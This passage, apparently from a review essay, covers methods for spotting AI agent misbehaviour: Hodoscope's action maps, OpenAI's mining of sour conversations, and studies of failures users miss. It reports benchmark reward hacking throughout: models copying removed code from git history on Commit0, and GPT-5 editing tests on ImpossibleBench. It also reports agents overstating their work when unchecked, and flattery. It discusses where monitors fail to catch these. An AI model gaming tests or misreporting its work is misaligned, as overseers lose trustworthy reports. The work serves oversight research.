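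score = w × d

Here w is a weight that rises with the density difference, and d is the distance on the map to the nearest action already on the list. Without d, the list might begin with twenty almost identical git commands. A near-copy of a listed action, with w = 1 and d = 0.1, scores 0.1, while a less distinctive action further away, with w = 0.5 and d = 2, scores 1.

### A flaw in a benchmark

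The tool's main discovery concerned Commit0, a test in which an agent rewrites code that the testers have removed from a real project. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and noticed a cluster of git commands that was distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model. The testers had left the project's full history in place, and the model was copying the original code from it. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair, which was to give agents a copy of the project without its history. The five affected models then took the test again:

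| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

These scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others lost two. A loss of two could be ordinary variation between runs. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its transcripts show the copying and it took almost four times as long without the shortcut.

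The other two findings were rediscoveries. On SWE-bench, the researchers compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others and found the git log exploit, which was already public. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions (2.0%) involved git log, but they formed a visible cluster. The researchers also compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have no honest solution, with its actions on the original, solvable tasks. Several kinds of cheating appeared as separate clusters, including editing the tests and writing code only to satisfy a particular test. In each investigation, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and opened no more than 12 actions.

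### Which step does the work

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues recorded how far down the reading list the first confirmed case appeared. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average positions over ten repeats, each with a random half of the actions:

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
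| No use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No descriptions, only the raw text | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper language models from 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that were confirmed cases | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The full method therefore reached a confirmed case 6 to 23 times sooner than reading at random. By then, a reviewer would have read the equivalent of less than 5% of an average transcript.

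Comparing groups, the idea behind the tool, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the cheating was rarest. Even there, results varied widely between repeats (an average of 62 with a standard deviation of 72). In the other two tests, starting where the group's own actions were most concentrated was enough, probably because the git commands formed one of the densest clusters. Density mattered in all three tests. Descriptions mattered most on SWE-bench, where without them the method did no better than random reading.

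The random-order figures depend almost entirely on how common the behaviour is. If K of N actions are confirmed cases, the first one appears on average at position (N + 1)/(K + 1) in a random order. For Commit0 this is 941/164, or about 6. A reviewer who read six random actions by MiniMax-M2.5 would probably have seen the exploit. It was harder to choose that model out of 15 and to recognise that using a git command was cheating.

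The reading-list figures leave out both of those steps. The researchers had already chosen the group of actions in which positions were counted, and a fixed rule, such as "the action edits a test file", identified the first case. A person who took git log for routine work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would have missed it. The first 20 actions on the list contained an average of only 1.2 confirmed cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so a reviewer who failed to recognise the first might not see another for some time.

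The researchers were their own reviewers, and two of the three had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looks like. Nobody else took part in the case studies, so the results don't show how often an ordinary reviewer would recognise a fault on the map or mistake a harmless habit for one. There is reason for caution, because the experiments with GROVE showed that people can prefer a display that makes their answers less accurate.

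### When every group has the same fault

Hodoscope depends on misbehaviour being unevenly spread. Its announcement, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, argues that cheating is unlikely to look identical in all models, so comparison should expose it. This is plausible for cheating that only the most capable models can manage, but less so when an easy shortcut is available to every model. For example, the announcement names Claude Opus as another model that copied code from the history in Commit0.

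When only some groups share a behaviour, the difference between one of them and all the other groups shrinks but does not disappear. If m of the other K − 1 groups show the behaviour at the same rate and the rest never do, the difference shrinks to a fraction 1 − m/(K − 1) of its full size. If five of 15 models cheat equally often and the others never cheat, 71% of the difference remains. None remains if all 15 cheat equally often, or if there are only two groups and both cheat equally often.

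A shortcut that every model takes on one test may still stand out if the reviewer compares that test with others. Zhong and colleagues found the cheating on ImpossibleBench by comparing tasks. The reviewer has to think of a useful comparison, but this requires less foresight than thinking of the misbehaviour.

Zhong and colleagues point out that the coloured map is not a significance test. Two groups of runs by the same model would produce red and blue areas by chance, and a map has many areas where this can happen. Actions from one run also resemble each other, so a single agent that ran git log 79 times could create as large a cluster as 79 agents that each ran it once. A reviewer can guard against both problems by looking for patterns in half of the runs, then counting how many runs in the other half contain the suspected behaviour.

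Very rare misbehaviour may not form a cluster, so a handful of harmful runs among 141,006 could go unnoticed on the map. The method could also miss the overstatement in the invented example of the coding agent. Hodoscope maps tool actions, which don't include the agent's final message, and a description of one action cannot show that a later claim contradicts it. But if the notice that nobody would check led the agent to run fewer tests, the part of the map for running tests would turn blue for the runs with the notice. This would give the reviewer a reason to compare the agent's claims with its tests.

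Once a person has recognised a new kind of misbehaviour, an LLM judge can look for it elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from their ImpossibleBench maps to a judge's instructions. With the weak model GPT-4o-mini as judge, the chance that it would rate a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 62% to 68%. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, that chance fell from 97% to 93%, and the share of cheating runs it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led the stronger judge to look for those six patterns and overlook others, so a company should test new instructions on labelled cases before relying on them.

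Describing and mapping the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action, which adds up for a company with many millions of actions. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system from the security company Rival. In its simplest form, it groups the steps of agent runs by their raw text and uses a language model only to name each group from a few examples. An AI agent can also build and refine the groups, and regular reports point out surprising behaviour in new runs. Unlike Hodoscope, Taxi does not rely on comparing sets of runs to decide what deserves attention. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code in the steps make grouping harder. Zhong and colleagues' results without descriptions suggest that this could be a serious weakness on some collections.

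### Conversations that turn sour

OpenAI's method needs no comparison group. Sheahan uses users' reactions to detect bad help, because people who receive it often react even if they do not know what went wrong. AI judges first search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. They then work out whether the chatbot did anything to cause this and quote the evidence. Finally, software clusters and summarises the diagnoses so that staff can see recurring faults.

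Some of the faults would be hard to recognise without the user's reaction. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the chatbot supplied one that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous and the code worked, so the mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data. In another conversation, the chatbot kept promising to deliver work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third chatbot ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. No single offer would have looked like a fault, but the repetition annoyed the user.

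The judges also found a probable scam by luck. A user wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card, and the judge mistook the distress in the message for the user's own.

As a check, Sheahan compared the clusters for three generations of ChatGPT models. The clusters matched differences that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. The judges had not been told what to expect, so the match is evidence that they respond to real differences, but it does not show how many unknown faults they miss.

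### What twice as likely means

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates, but the usefulness of a doubling depends on them:

| Rate in other conversations | Rate where mood worsened | Other conversations to read for a 95% chance of one case | Worsened conversations to read for the same chance |
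|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 149 | 74 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2,995 | 1,497 |
| 0.001% | 0.002% | About 300,000 | About 150,000 |

The rate in the first row is close to the rate of severe overselling in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the study of 8,600 coding sessions. In that row, 96% of the worsened conversations would still contain no case, and in the second row, 99.8%. Reading only worsened conversations halves the work. Hodoscope reduced it by a factor of 6 to 23 in its three tests, though on very different material.

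Most violations would also occur in conversations where the mood doesn't worsen. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and violations are twice as common in those as in the rest, those conversations contain 9.5% of all violations (0.10/1.05). If it worsens in 20%, they contain a third.

The search therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the judge that diagnoses the fault. For a judge with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, doubling the rate of violations from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share of flags that are correct only from 1.8% to 3.5%. Clustering the flags helps if the false alarms are scattered and the real faults recur, but a judge that repeats the same mistake will produce a convincing cluster of false alarms.

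Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, show how many such mistakes a first pass can make. A language model searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which developers objected to or corrected what an agent did, and it extracted 29,896. A second pass by a language model rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected episodes, the developer had not complained, and the model in the first pass had applied its own idea of good conduct. Human experts accepted 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes, so a second check can make this kind of evidence fairly reliable.

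The doubling may overstate or understate how much users' moods reveal about misbehaviour. A judge that sees an annoyed user may be more likely to decide that the chatbot broke a rule. Long conversations also give the user more time to become annoyed and the chatbot more chances to misbehave. Comparing conversations of similar length and hiding the user's reactions from the judge that looks for violations would help separate these effects.

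### Faults that users do not notice

Many failures produce no visible reaction from the user. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures, broadly defined to include ordinary mistakes, in 63% of them. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, a clear sign in 12% and mixed signs in the rest. In one common kind of failure, the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

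The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so could not react to the answer. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. OpenAI's judges also look for subtle changes of tone, which might reveal some of the invisible failures.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the old opening messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and they report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But these were all single exchanges with no reply from the user, so most failures were almost bound to count as invisible. The test shows that newer models fail less often, but not whether today's users notice more of the failures.

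Skilled users are more likely to notice failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures among the least fluent users left no visible sign, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent users. If both groups experienced the same number of failures, the fluent users would have more than five times as many visible ones. A company that relies on users' reactions would learn most about the faults that affect its most experienced users, and might underestimate those that affect beginners.

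The same problem applies to overstatement. Agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues kept, so developers catch some of it. But a developer can object only after discovering that the report was wrong. If an agent overstates its results mainly when nobody will check, users won't know to complain about most cases.

Some faults even please users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic research in which conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied had severe potential to distort beliefs. If users' moods worsen half as often in such conversations as in others, reviewers who read only conversations where moods worsened will find fewer of them than reviewers who read at random. The method might also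 have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, because users liked it in OpenAI's test.

Comparing groups could find a fault that users like, such as flattery, if the new model has it and the old one does not. If every model flatters its users equally, neither method will reveal it. Answers written by people could then serve as the comparison group, but someone would have to collect them for the same questions, and they can contain flattery too.
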